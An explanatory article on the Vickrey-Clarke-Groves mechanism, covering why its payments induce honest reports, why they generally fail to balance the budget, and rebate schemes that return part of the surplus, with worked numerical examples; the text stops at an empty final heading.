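# The VCG mechanism's budget-balance problem and its difficulties with iterative learning

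## How does the VCG mechanism get honest reports?

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a procedure for making a joint decision when only the participants know what each outcome is worth to them. Participants report their values, a central body picks the outcome with the greatest total reported value, and each participant pays an amount that depends on the others' reports. Under this payment rule, no one gains by lying. Standard applications include auctions, decisions about public projects, and routing traffic through a network whose links belong to different owners.

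Two well-known difficulties with the mechanism stem from the way its payments work. The payments rarely add up to zero, so money leaves the group or has to come in from outside. The mechanism also assumes a single round of reports, whereas learning algorithms run for many rounds and give participants a chance to adjust at each one.

### The setting

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an outcome and a payment for each participant. The participants are called *agents* and can be people, firms or computers. Whoever runs the mechanism is the *centre*. An agent's *type* is its private information, usually how much each outcome is worth to it. In a *direct* mechanism, each agent's message is a report of its type, which may be false. A *payment* is money an agent hands over, so a negative payment is money it receives.

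Agents have *quasilinear utility*, which means that if agent $i$ values outcome $x$ at $v_i(x)$ and pays $p_i$, its utility is $v_i(x) - p_i$. Values are measured in money, so it makes sense to add up different agents' values. Quasilinear utility also assumes that paying for one thing never changes what an agent would pay for another, which is not quite true of people. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, describe a voter who would pay 22 to get option B instead of C, and 32 to get A instead of B, but only 50 (not the sum of 54) to get A instead of C, because the first payment leaves the voter poorer.

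Designers want a mechanism to have several properties at once. It is *efficient* if it chooses the outcome with the greatest total value, leaving payments aside. It is *dominant-strategy truthful* if honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others do. (It is *Bayesian truthful*, a weaker standard, if honest reporting is best on average, given shared beliefs about types and assuming the others report honestly.) It satisfies *individual rationality* if no agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. It has *budget balance* if the payments sum to zero. A positive sum is a *surplus*, and a negative sum is a *deficit*, which somebody outside the group has to cover.

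The obvious payment rules fail to get honest reports even when only a single item is for sale, as Nisan shows with two examples in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. If whoever reports the highest value gets the item for free, everybody exaggerates. If the winner pays their own bid, someone who values the item at 100 and honestly bids 100 gains nothing by winning. They would do better to bid just above the second-highest bid, but they don't know what that is and have to guess.

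### The Groves payment

The way out is to tie each agent's payoff to the total value for everybody. Write $\hat v_j$ for the values agent $j$ reports, and $x^*$ for the outcome with the greatest total reported value, which is the one the centre chooses. The *Groves payment* for agent $i$ is

$$p_i = h_i(\hat v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*)$$

Here $\hat v_{-i}$ stands for the reports of everyone except $i$, and $h_i$ can be any function of those reports. So agent $i$ pays an amount it cannot influence and receives the total value the others get from the outcome.

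The proof that honesty is dominant takes a few lines. Let $v_i$ be agent $i$'s true values. Its utility is the true value of the outcome minus the payment:

$$u_i = v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*) - h_i(\hat v_{-i})$$

The last term does not depend on $i$'s report, so $i$ can ignore it. The other two terms add up to the total value of $x^*$, using $i$'s true values and the others' reported values. Agent $i$'s report affects this total only by changing which outcome the centre picks. If $i$ reports honestly, the centre picks the outcome that maximises this total, so $i$ cannot do better by lying.

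The argument does not assume that the other agents are honest or that $i$ knows anything about them. The outcome is also efficient, because the centre maximises total reported value and the reports are true. *Classic Mechanism Design*, a chapter of David Parkes's doctoral dissertation, gives this form of the proof and a converse from Green and Laffont, which states that if agents may have any values, no other payments make an efficient direct mechanism dominant-strategy truthful. A designer who wants both properties can then choose only $h_i$.

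Groves's original result was narrower than the one that now carries his name. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a firm whose head allocates resources among divisions based on what the division managers report. Managers who maximise only their own division's profit may gain by sending false information. Groves therefore proposed giving each manager the division's own profit, plus the profit the head expects from all the other divisions, minus a constant. This is the formula above in a different form. But he proved only that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is each manager's best choice if the other managers also report honestly.

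### The pivotal payment

The choice of $h_i$ that gives the VCG mechanism its usual form is the best total the others could have reached without agent $i$. Let $x^*_{-i}$ be the outcome the centre would choose if $i$ were absent. The *VCG (pivotal) payment* is then

$$p_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*)$$

This is the loss that $i$'s presence causes the others. An agent pays only if its report changes the outcome, in which case it is called *pivotal* and pays the loss that the change causes the others. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, arrived at the idea while looking for a way to stop people understating their demand for goods such as parks or defence, which everyone enjoys whether or not they pay. In his scheme, each person owes a fixed charge, which their own report cannot alter, plus a variable charge that depends on how far their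 report moves the quantity supplied.

With a single item for sale, the pivotal payment produces the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the bids are 100, 80 and 50. Without the top bidder, the item would go to the second, and the others would have a total value of 80. With the top bidder present, the others get nothing, so the winner pays 80. Removing either loser wouldn't change who gets the item, so the losers pay zero.

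Vickrey proposed this auction in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* and gave a direct argument for bidding honestly. Bidding below your true value cannot lower the price you pay if you win, but it can lose you the item at a price you would have been glad to pay. Bidding above your true value only matters when it wins you the item for more than it is worth to you. Vickrey also saw a practical benefit, since bidders only need to work out what the item is worth to them and no longer need to research what their rivals might bid.

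Pivotal payments can also be negative. Kevin Leyton-Brown's lecture slides *VCG* give an example with a network in which each link belongs to a different agent and the centre wants the cheapest route across. The cheapest route costs 5, of which the owner of one link bears 3 and the other owners bear 2. Without that link, the cheapest route would cost 6. The owner's payment is $(-6) - (-2) = -4$, so the owner receives 4 for carrying traffic at a cost of 3. Four is also the highest cost the owner could have declared without losing the traffic, much as 80 was the lowest bid that could have won the auction. In both cases, the agent's report determines whether it gets the deal, at a price set by the others' reports.

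### A project worth 10 to three agents

This example shows both the incentive to report honestly and the budget-balance problem. Three agents must decide whether to build something. After subtracting each agent's share of the construction cost, the project is worth 30 to agent 1, 20 to agent 2 and −40 to agent 3. Not building is worth 0 to everyone. The total value of building is 10, so the efficient choice is to build.

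| Agent | Value of the project | Others' total without this agent | Others' total with the project | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | 0 (no project) | −20 | 20 | +10 |
| 2 | +20 | 0 (no project) | −10 | 10 | +10 |
| 3 | −40 | +50 (project) | +50 | 0 | −40 |
| Sum | +10 | | | 30 | −20 |

Without agent 1, agents 2 and 3 would not build the project, because their combined value for it is −20, and they would get 0. Agent 1's report causes the project to be built, which leaves them 20 worse off, so agent 1 pays 20. By the same reasoning, agent 2 pays 10. Agent 3 pays nothing, because the project would be built even without agent 3.

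None of the three agents gains by lying. Agent 1 pays 20 whatever it reports above 20, so exaggerating changes nothing, and a report below 20 would stop a project that leaves it 10 better off. Agent 3 has the strongest motive to lie, and it could stop the project by reporting a loss of more than 50. But it would then be pivotal and have to pay the 50 that the other two lose, which is more than the 40 it would lose from the project.

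The centre collects 30 on a project whose total gain is 10, so the three agents together end up at −20 after payments. They would have been at 0 if nobody had proposed the project, so the efficient decision leaves the group worse off unless the 30 is returned to them. The centre cannot return it in equal shares, because an agent who can change the total collected would then have a reason to misreport. Tideman and Tullock work through a very similar case, in which two voters value an option at 30 and 40 and a third values the alternative at 60. The charges total 50, again on a gain of 10, and Tideman and Tullock conclude that the money must be wasted or given to people who did not vote. Small groups make the problem look worse than it would be in a large electorate, where one person's report rarely changes the result and most people would pay nothing.

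Agent 3 ends up with −40 and no compensation. Whether that violates individual rationality depends on what happens if it stays out. If staying out would spare it the project, it would get 0, so taking part leaves it worse off. If the other two would build the project anyway, it gets −40 either way and loses nothing by taking part. Tideman and Tullock adopt the second reading, which they call "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". *Classic Mechanism Design* adopts the first, with a payoff of zero for staying out, and so guarantees individual rationality only under extra conditions. One of these is that no agent places a negative value on what the others would choose without it. Agent 3 does, so the condition fails here. Compensating agent 3 for its reported loss would not work, because it would then report a larger loss.

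Dominant-strategy truthfulness also protects only against agents who act alone. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both report 45. Either report is enough to outweigh agent 3's 40, so neither agent is pivotal, the project goes ahead and nobody pays anything. Agent 1 can also help agent 2 without any agreement between them. If agent 1 reports 45 while agent 2 stays honest, agent 1 still pays 20, but agent 2's payment falls from 10 to 0. Tideman and Tullock admit that coalitions can exploit the procedure, though they suspect that it is less vulnerable than most voting methods.

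### What "one-shot" means

The VCG mechanism runs in a single round. Each agent sends one message containing its whole valuation, which gives a value for every possible outcome. The centre computes the exact optimum, recomputes it with each agent left out in turn to set the payments, and announces the results. *Classic Mechanism Design* calls this "a completely centralized solution to a decentralized problem". It requires a lot of communication and computation. In an auction of 30 different items where bidders care about combinations, a whole valuation covers more than a billion possible bundles.

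The proof needs these assumptions. If the centre chooses a good outcome instead of the best one, an agent may be able to get a better one with a false report, and the step showing that no lie can beat the maximum no longer holds. The proof depends just as much on the process ending once the reports are in. Agent $i$ cannot affect $h_i$ because the others report without seeing $i$'s report. If they could see it and respond, $i$'s message might change their reports and therefore $h_i$.

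People may also misreport if their reports can affect later decisions. In Tideman and Tullock's scheme for public goods, an official assigns each voter a basic share of the cost before the vote. They insist that the official must never consider that voter's past reports, because voters would then misstate their demand now to get a smaller share later. Vickrey raised a similar concern in 1961 about an agency that sets a market price from traders' reports. When conditions keep changing, the agency would struggle to convince traders that tactical behaviour now will not affect the price later.

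The one-shot assumptions are even harder to meet in machine learning. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, study agents who train a shared model by repeatedly exchanging parameters with their neighbours, with no central server. They object that VCG needs a server to gather everyone's true functions or gradients and to collect the payments, and that one-shot payment schemes do not carry over to training that takes many rounds. A more basic obstacle is that even an honest agent in their setting would have no exact valuation to report, because it does not know the distribution its own data come from and sees its objective only through noisy gradient estimates, one batch of data at a time.

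## Why do VCG payments leave a surplus or a deficit?

The three agents in the project example paid 30 for a decision that gained them 10. To make the payments sum to zero while keeping the reports honest and the choice efficient, a designer can adjust only the term $h_i$ in each Groves payment, and in most problems no choice of the $h_i$ works.

### Why only Groves payments work

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont, 1977) proved the converse mentioned earlier, that only Groves payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy when the mechanism chooses the efficient outcome. Hold the other agents' reports fixed, and write $V(x)$ for the total value they report for outcome $x$. Agent $i$'s payment can depend on its own report only through the outcome, because if two reports led to the same outcome at different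 prices, $i$ would always send the cheaper one, truthful or not. So $i$ faces a single price $p(x)$ for each outcome it can bring about. Let $h(x) = p(x) + V(x)$. The payment is a Groves payment exactly when $h(x)$ is the same for every outcome.

Suppose $h$ is not constant across outcomes, and $h(a)$ is 5 more than $h(b)$. If agents may have any values, $i$ might have values for which $a$ beats $b$ by only 1 in total value, with every other outcome far behind. An honest report brings about $a$ and leaves $i$ with $v_i(a) + V(a) - h(a)$. A false report that brings about $b$ leaves $i$ with $v_i(b) + V(b) - h(b)$. The false report lowers total value by 1 but lowers $h$ by 5, so $i$ gains 4 by lying. Only a constant $h$ rules this out for every possible type.

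The argument works only if that nearly indifferent type exists. Suppose everyone knows that agent $i$'s value for a project is either −10 or +10, and that the others' total always lies between −5 and 5. The centre could then charge $i$ an extra 3 whenever the project goes ahead, and $i$ still wouldn't lie, because $i$ is never nearly indifferent. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that Groves payments are the only option on any "smoothly connected" set of valuations (roughly, one where a smooth path within the set joins any two valuations), and gave an example where other payments work because the set lacks this property. Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, found a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient, and that covers valuations with kinks.

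When each type is a single number, calculus gives the same answer and shows where $h_i$ comes from. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, observe that the honesty requirement determines how fast $i$'s payment must change as its reported type changes. Integrating that rate gives the payment up to a constant of integration, which is $h_i$.

### The balance condition

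Let $W$ be the total value of the efficient outcome. Each agent's value appears in the payments of the other $n-1$ agents, so adding up the Groves payments gives

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i h_i(v_{-i}) - (n-1)\,W(v)$$

The budget balances only if the payments sum to zero for every combination of types. This requires $W$ to be a sum of $n$ terms, where the $i$-th term does not depend on agent $i$'s type.

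Groves payments give each agent $i$ a utility of $W - h_i$, so the $n$ agents' utilities sum to $nW - \sum_i h_i$. With a balanced budget, they must sum to $W$, so the $h_i$ must sum to $(n-1)W$. This is hard to achieve because $W$ depends on every agent's type, but $h_i$ cannot depend on agent $i$'s type.

Two agents and a project are enough to show the failure. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the agents' values for the project, net of their shares of the cost. The efficient choice is to build if the sum is positive, so $W = \max(0, t_1 + t_2)$, and balance requires

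$$W(t_1, t_2) = h_1(t_2) + h_2(t_1)$$

Now let each type be either 1 or −1. Adding the equations for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ puts $h_1(1) + h_1(-1) + h_2(1) + h_2(-1)$ on the right-hand side. Adding the equations for $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ puts exactly the same four terms there. So the left-hand sides must agree too:

$$W(1,1) + W(-1,-1) = W(1,-1) + W(-1,1)$$

But the left side is $2 + 0$ and the right side is $0 + 0$, so balance would require $2 = 0$ whatever the functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ are. They can only spread the discrepancy of 2 over the four cases, so at least one case has an imbalance of ½ or more. Pivotal payments total 1 in each of the two cases where the agents disagree, and 0 when they agree.

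The argument extends to any number of agents. If each agent has two possible types, there are $2^n$ combinations. Each combination gets a plus sign if an even number of agents have their second type and a minus sign otherwise. Changing only agent $i$'s type flips the sign but leaves $h_i$ unchanged, so all the $h_i$ cancel out of the signed sum. Balance therefore requires the signed sum of $W$ to be zero. Yi, Wang and Li (2018), in *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments*, credit this identity to earlier work by Walker and apply it to agents who each value a project at either $r$ or $-nr$. A single objector makes the project inefficient, so $W$ is $nr$ when everyone is in favour and zero otherwise. The signed sum is then $nr$ rather than zero.

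The imbalance grows without limit as $r$ grows. Yi and colleagues conclude that if agents may have any values and no outside money is available, no efficient and truthful mechanism can keep the waste below a fixed amount. Letting the permitted waste grow with the value that agents get from the outcome does not help, because in their example that value is zero whenever anybody objects, and the waste in those cases still has to grow with $r$. The conclusion depends on agents being able to dislike an outcome. If values are never negative, pivotal payments never add up to more than the total value of what the group chose.

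### How often balance fails

These proofs only require one combination of types where the budget doesn't balance, but such combinations are not rare enough for a designer to ignore. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, proved that for a broad class of problems with money transfers, any mechanism immune to lying gives non-optimal results "virtually everywhere". Leftover money counts as non-optimal here because the agents would all be better off sharing it.

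Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the result well beyond quasilinear utility. They consider any economy whose members cannot be separated into groups with no potentially conflicting interests. In such an economy, every continuous mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy gives non-optimal allocations on an open and dense set of preferences. This means that wherever the mechanism reaches an optimum, some arbitrarily small change in preferences makes its allocation non-optimal (the set is dense), and wherever it doesn't, every sufficiently small change leaves its allocation non-optimal (the set is open). The result covers economies with public goods and also barter, in which people exchange goods they already own. It also covers indirect mechanisms that have dominant strategies, so replacing reports of types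 with another kind of message does not avoid the problem.

The theorem's continuity condition matters because pivotal payments for a yes-or-no project are exactly zero whenever nobody is pivotal. For example, two agents with types near $(1,1)$ pay nothing, even if their types change slightly. When the decision is how much to build, nearly every report changes the amount a little, so nearly everyone owes something. The theorem shows that failures occur on an open and dense set, but it doesn't show how large they are. Such a set can have a low probability, and the loss at a typical point in it may be small.

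One can also require optimal outcomes and ask how often people could gain by lying. *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules* (Tierney, 2016) identified a large class of quasilinear exchange economies in which opportunities to gain by lying are dense under any efficient rule. For typical economies outside that class, some rules are at least locally safe from manipulation.

### Why projects leave a surplus and trades a deficit

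The balance condition shows that there will be an imbalance, but whether it is a surplus or a deficit depends on whether an agent's presence harms or helps the others.

In a public project, the other agents could choose any of the same outcomes if agent $i$ were absent. Their best total value without $i$ is therefore at least as large as their total value with $i$, so the pivotal payment is never negative. If any agent is pivotal, the centre has money left over, as in the three-agent project.

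A trade works differently because the seller brings something that the buyer cannot get alone. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and its owner values keeping it at 6. Trading is efficient, and the gain is 4. Without the buyer, the seller would keep an item worth 6, so the buyer pays 6 for the seller's loss. Without the seller, the buyer would have nothing instead of an item worth 10, so the seller receives 10 for the buyer's gain. The centre takes in 6 and pays out 10, leaving a deficit of 4, which equals the gain from the trade.

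The deficit arises because VCG payments give each trader the whole gain from the trade. The buyer pays 6 for something worth 10 and so gains 4, and the seller also gains 4. The trade itself creates only 4, so somebody else has to supply the other 4. The centre could recover its money by charging each trader a fixed fee of 2 for taking part, which would not affect their honesty. But a buyer with a value of 7 would then pay 8 in total and would prefer not to take part.

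### Trade between two strangers

Relaxing the truthfulness requirement looks more promising, because budgets can balance if a mechanism only has to be Bayesian truthful, meaning that honesty is each agent's best strategy on average. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, construct balanced payments of this kind for firms that share an input. However, some agents may expect to lose by taking part.

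Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem is unavoidable for a single buyer and seller. They assumed that each trader knows their own value for an item and regards the other's as an independent random draw from some interval. The two intervals overlap, and every value within them is possible. Under these conditions, no mechanism can be efficient, Bayesian truthful and individually rational without an outside subsidy, even if individual rationality only requires that traders who know their own value do not expect to lose. The theorem also covers haggling and other indirect mechanisms, because for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a direct mechanism with the same results in which the traders report honestly.

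The proof gives the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the cumulative distributions of the seller's and buyer's values. The subsidy is

$$\int_{a_2}^{b_1} \bigl(1 - F_2(t)\bigr)\,F_1(t)\,dt$$

where $a_2$ is the buyer's lowest possible value and $b_1$ the seller's highest. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, this comes to 1/6. The expected gain from efficient trade is also 1/6, since the buyer has the higher value half the time and the average difference is then 1/3. So the subsidy has to be as large as everything the traders gain, which is the same deficit that the VCG mechanism runs on average. Weakening the honesty requirement has saved nothing.

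Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. For the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best mechanism trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson can achieve the same outcome. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Buyers offer less than their value and sellers ask for more than theirs, so trades with a small gain don't happen. 9 in 16 of the worthwhile trades take place, and these account for about 84% of the possible gain.

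The theorem, like the uniqueness of Groves payments, no longer holds if there are gaps in the possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, all equally likely. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is efficient, voluntary and budget-balanced, and gives neither side a reason to lie. If every value in between is even slightly possible, no mechanism has all four properties. The theorem also relies on quasilinear utility. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) instead assumes that people want the item more as they get richer, and finds that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect their utility too strongly.

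### A test for balance with voluntary participation

Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, turned the trading result into a test for a much wider class of problems. Start with the type of each agent that has the least to gain from taking part, which they call the "most reluctant" type. Call it $s_i$, and let $r_i(s_i)$ be what that type would get by staying out. Their generalized VCG mechanism is the Groves mechanism with

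$$h_i = W(s_i, v_{-i}) - r_i(s_i)$$

This leaves the most reluctant type with exactly what it would expect from staying out, and every other type with at least that much.

No efficient, Bayesian truthful and individually rational mechanism collects more from any agent on average than the generalized VCG mechanism does. If two Bayesian truthful mechanisms choose the same outcomes, an agent's expected payoffs under them differ only by a constant. To collect more, a mechanism would therefore have to lower the expected payoff of every type by the same amount, and the most reluctant type would then drop out. So if the generalized VCG mechanism runs a deficit on average, every mechanism with these three properties does too.

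Conversely, if the generalized VCG mechanism does not run an expected deficit, a designer can take a balanced Bayesian truthful mechanism and add fixed transfers between the agents so that nobody expects to lose. These transfers sum to zero and do not depend on anyone's report, so the mechanism remains balanced and truthful. Efficiency, Bayesian truthfulness, voluntary participation and exact balance are therefore compatible if and only if the generalized VCG mechanism does not run an expected deficit.

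For the buyer and seller, the most reluctant types are a seller with the highest possible value and a buyer with the lowest. If both values range from 0 to 1, the payments are the same as in the example above: the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's. Every worthwhile trade then produces a deficit, so the mechanism fails the test, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem follows in a few lines. Now suppose a company owns the item and wants to give it to whichever of its divisions values it most. A division that stays out gets nothing, so the most reluctant type is one with a value of zero. The payments are those of a second-price auction, which are never negative, so the mechanism easily passes the test. Trade is harder because one of the agents already owns the item and can refuse to part with it.

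The test also qualifies the rule that public projects produce a surplus. In the three-agent project, the agents' shares of the construction cost were fixed in advance, and pivotal payments came on top. Suppose instead that anyone can decline to take part and pay nothing. If a project costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of three agents, it is worth building because its total value is 12. Any two agents' values add up to 8, which is 2 short of the cost, so each agent is pivotal and pays 2. These payments raise only 6 of the 10 needed. Krishna and Perry show that the payments always fall short when a project's total value exceeds its cost, and that no efficient and voluntary mechanism can be sure of covering the cost. Fixing the shares in advance covers the cost, but only by charging people who may not want the project.

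These results also require types without gaps. Krishna and Perry describe an auction with two bidders. The first has a value from 0 to 3, and the second has a value either from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3. If a second-price auction also charges the second bidder a fee of 1/6 for reporting a value in the upper range, it is still efficient and Bayesian truthful, and it raises more money than the VCG mechanism. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the efficient mechanism that raises the most money when types can have such gaps.

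### The quadratic exception

Some problems do satisfy the balance condition. In the best-known case, Groves and Loeb showed in 1975 that the budget can balance exactly while truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy, if there are at least three agents and their valuations are quadratic functions of a suitable form.

Laffont and Maskin give a test that explains why. If $W$ is a sum of terms that each leave out one agent's type, then differentiating it once with respect to every agent's type gives zero, because each term disappears when its missing type comes up. For smooth problems the converse is also true. In the quadratic case, agent $i$ values a quantity $K$ of some public good at $\theta_i K - K^2/2$, where $\theta_i$ is its type. The best $K$ is the average of the types, which gives

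$$W = \frac{(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_n)^2}{2n}$$

Expanding the square produces terms that each involve at most two agents. With three or more agents, each term leaves out at least one agent, so the test is passed. With two agents, the term in $\theta_1\theta_2$ involves both of them, so balance is impossible.

The same thing happens when a group has to agree on an estimate. Suppose each of $N$ agents has a private mean $m_i$, such as the average of its own measurements, and the group picks a common estimate $x$. Agent $i$ bears a cost of $(x - m_i)^2$. The total cost is lowest when $x$ is the average of the $m_i$, and that lowest cost is

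$$C = \sum_i m_i^2 - \frac{\bigl(\sum_i m_i\bigr)^2}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j<k}(m_j - m_k)^2$$

The second form makes the solution easy to see. The cost is a sum over pairs of agents, and for each pair there are $N-2$ agents outside it. Since $W = -C$, the $h_i$ have to add up to $-(N-1)C$. Splitting each pair's term equally among the agents outside the pair gives

$$h_i = -\frac{N-1}{N(N-2)} \sum_{\substack{j<k \\ j,k \neq i}} (m_j - m_k)^2$$

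This formula doesn't use $m_i$, so honesty remains a dominant strategy, and the payments sum to zero for any set of means. When $N = 2$, the formula divides by zero because there is nobody outside the pair.

With private means of 0, 3 and 6, the common estimate is 3. A Groves payment here equals $h_i$ plus the cost borne by the others:

| Agent | Private mean | Own cost | Others' cost | $h_i$ | Payment |
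|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 18 | −24 | −6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| Sum | | 18 | 36 | −36 | 0 |

The two agents at the extremes each pay 3 to the one in the middle. Under pivotal payments, the outer agents would each have paid 4.5, leaving a surplus of 9. Agents still don't gain by lying. If agent 1 reports −3, the estimate moves to 2 and the agent's cost falls from 9 to 4, but its payment rises from 3 to 11.

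The exception is narrow because it depends on where the private information enters as well as on the shape of the values. Laffont and Maskin consider agents who value $K$ at $K - \theta_i K^2$, which is also quadratic in $K$, but here the type multiplies the squared term. $W$ is then $n^2/(4\sum_i \theta_i)$, which mixes all the types together, and the budget cannot be balanced with any number of agents. Balance is therefore possible when agents have private means, but not if they also have private information about how much they mind an error. Laffont and Maskin found that several other families, with logarithms, exponentials or cubes in place of the quadratic, fail as well. They conjectured that the quadratic case was the only non-trivial one that worked, but Tian found a richer set of balancing preferences in 1996, which Healy and Jain (2017) later used in *Generalized Groves–Ledyard mechanisms*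 to build new mechanisms for public goods.

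## How much of the imbalance can be removed, and at what cost?

Outside the quadratic case and a few like it, a mechanism that is both efficient and dominant-strategy truthful leaves some imbalance, though often a small one. To balance the budget exactly, the designer must accept either a less efficient decision or a weaker kind of truthfulness.

### Returning the surplus

Sharing the surplus equally would reward misreporting, because losing bidders could increase their shares by overbidding. In the auction with bids of 100, 80 and 50, suppose the three bidders own the item jointly, so no outside seller keeps the 80 that the winner pays. An equal split gives each bidder 26.67. If the second bidder bids 99 instead of 80, the winner pays 99 and each share rises to 33.

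A rebate does no harm to honesty if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report, because it is then just part of $h_i$. In 2006, Cavallo, in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, proposed giving each of the $n$ agents $1/n$ of the second-highest bid among the others. Write the bids in descending order as $v_1, v_2, v_3$ and so on. For the top two bidders, the second-highest bid among the others is $v_3$. For everyone else it is $v_2$. The rebates add up to

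$$\frac{2v_3 + (n-2)v_2}{n} = v_2 - \frac{2(v_2 - v_3)}{n}$$

so $2(v_2 - v_3)/n$ is left over. In the example, the top two bidders receive 16.67 each and the third receives 26.67, which leaves 20 of the original 80. There is never a deficit, because no rebate exceeds $v_2/n$, and nobody does worse than in an ordinary second-price auction. The rule does assume a fixed group of bidders. If anyone could join, people with no use for the item would turn up to collect a rebate.

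For other problems, Cavallo's general rule pays agent $i$ a share $1/n$ of the smallest surplus that any report by $i$ could produce, given the others' reports. For a yes-or-no project with unrestricted values, that smallest surplus is always zero, because agent $i$ could have favored the others' choice so strongly that nobody was pivotal. The rule therefore returns none of the 30 collected in the three-agent project. Cavallo proved that with unrestricted values, no efficient, dominant-strategy truthful and individually rational mechanism can return more without risking a deficit.

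In 1997, Bailey had proposed giving each agent $1/n$ of the surplus that would arise if that agent were absent. For a single item, this is the same as Cavallo's rule. In the three-agent project, Bailey's rule returns 16.67 of the 30, but in other cases it pays out more than the centre collects. If the values are 10, 10 and −5, nobody is pivotal and the centre collects nothing, yet it owes 3.33 in rebates.

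### The best rebates for a single item

Cavallo also argued that no anonymous rule could ever return more than his in a single-item auction. This turned out to be wrong. Suppose each agent gets $1/(n-2)$ of the second-highest bid among the others. The total is $v_2 + 2v_3/(n-2)$, which is too much. Now deduct $2/((n-2)(n-3))$ of the third-highest bid among the others. The terms in $v_3$ cancel, and the amount left over is only

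$$\frac{6\,v_4}{(n-2)(n-3)}$$

With ten bidders, this is at most 10.7% of the price, while Cavallo's rule can leave 20%.

A rule can go on adding corrections of alternating sign, down to the lowest bid. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, and Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, independently found the coefficients that make the worst case as good as possible. With five bidders, each receives 11/45 of the second-highest bid among the others, minus 1/9 of the third-highest, plus 1/15 of the fourth-highest. If the bids are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, this returns 2.73 of the 3 collected, and Cavallo's rule returns 2.60. In general, the share of the price that the best rule can fail to return is at most

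$$\frac{n-1}{2^{n-1}-1}$$

| Bidders | Most that Cavallo's rule leaves over | Most that the best rule leaves over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 40% | 26.7% |
| 7 | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.004% |

Once the group is large, each extra bidder roughly halves this rule's loss. No other efficient, dominant-strategy truthful rule that avoids deficits has a better worst case, but Cavallo's rule can do better on average. If bidders' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this rule leaves an average of 0.089 undistributed with five bidders, compared with 0.067 under Cavallo's rule. With ten bidders, it leaves 0.008, compared with 0.018.

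### More items, and public projects

These results extend to auctions of several identical units, provided each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Guo and Conitzer show that without that condition, no rule can guarantee to return anything.

Requiring individual rationality can also leave much more money over when there are several items. Moulin considers agents who each want one of several identical items, and measures the leftover money as a share of the total value of the efficient allocation. With one item fewer than there are agents, no individually rational mechanism has a smaller worst-case loss than the VCG mechanism, whose payments can equal that entire value. Dropping individual rationality reduces the loss considerably. With three agents and two items, Moulin's best rule pays each agent 3/5 of the lower of the other two agents' values minus 1/5 of the higher,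 and the worst-case loss falls from 100% to 40%. But under this rule, an agent who values the item at 0 when the others value it at 10 and 1 gets no item and has to pay 1.4.

The same concession makes rebates possible for public projects. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, studies a project that costs 1, which $n$ agents each value at between 0 and 1. If they don't build it, each keeps $1/n$. Let $s$ be the sum of the agents' values. The best achievable total is then $s + g$, where $g = \max(1-s, 0)$ is the amount by which the values fall short of the cost. The budget would balance if each agent's term were

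$$h_i = s_{-i} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,g$$

where $s_{-i}$ is the sum of the others' values. This isn't allowed, because $g$ depends on agent $i$'s own report.

Guo's mechanism estimates $g$ instead. It fills in agent $i$'s missing value with each of the other agents' values in turn and averages the results. The error in this estimate is a known function of the unknown total $s$, so the mechanism can estimate that error in the same way, then the error in the second estimate, and so on. A small extra charge covers any remaining deficit.

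Guo proved that the share of welfare lost in the worst case goes to zero as the number of agents, $n$, grows. The best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values was $(n+1)/(2n)$ of the possible welfare, which tends to one half. But Guo's bound on the loss shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\log\log n$. For a million agents, $\log\log n$ is only about 2.6, so the theorem shows what is possible in the limit but guarantees little for groups of realistic size.

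### Ignoring one agent

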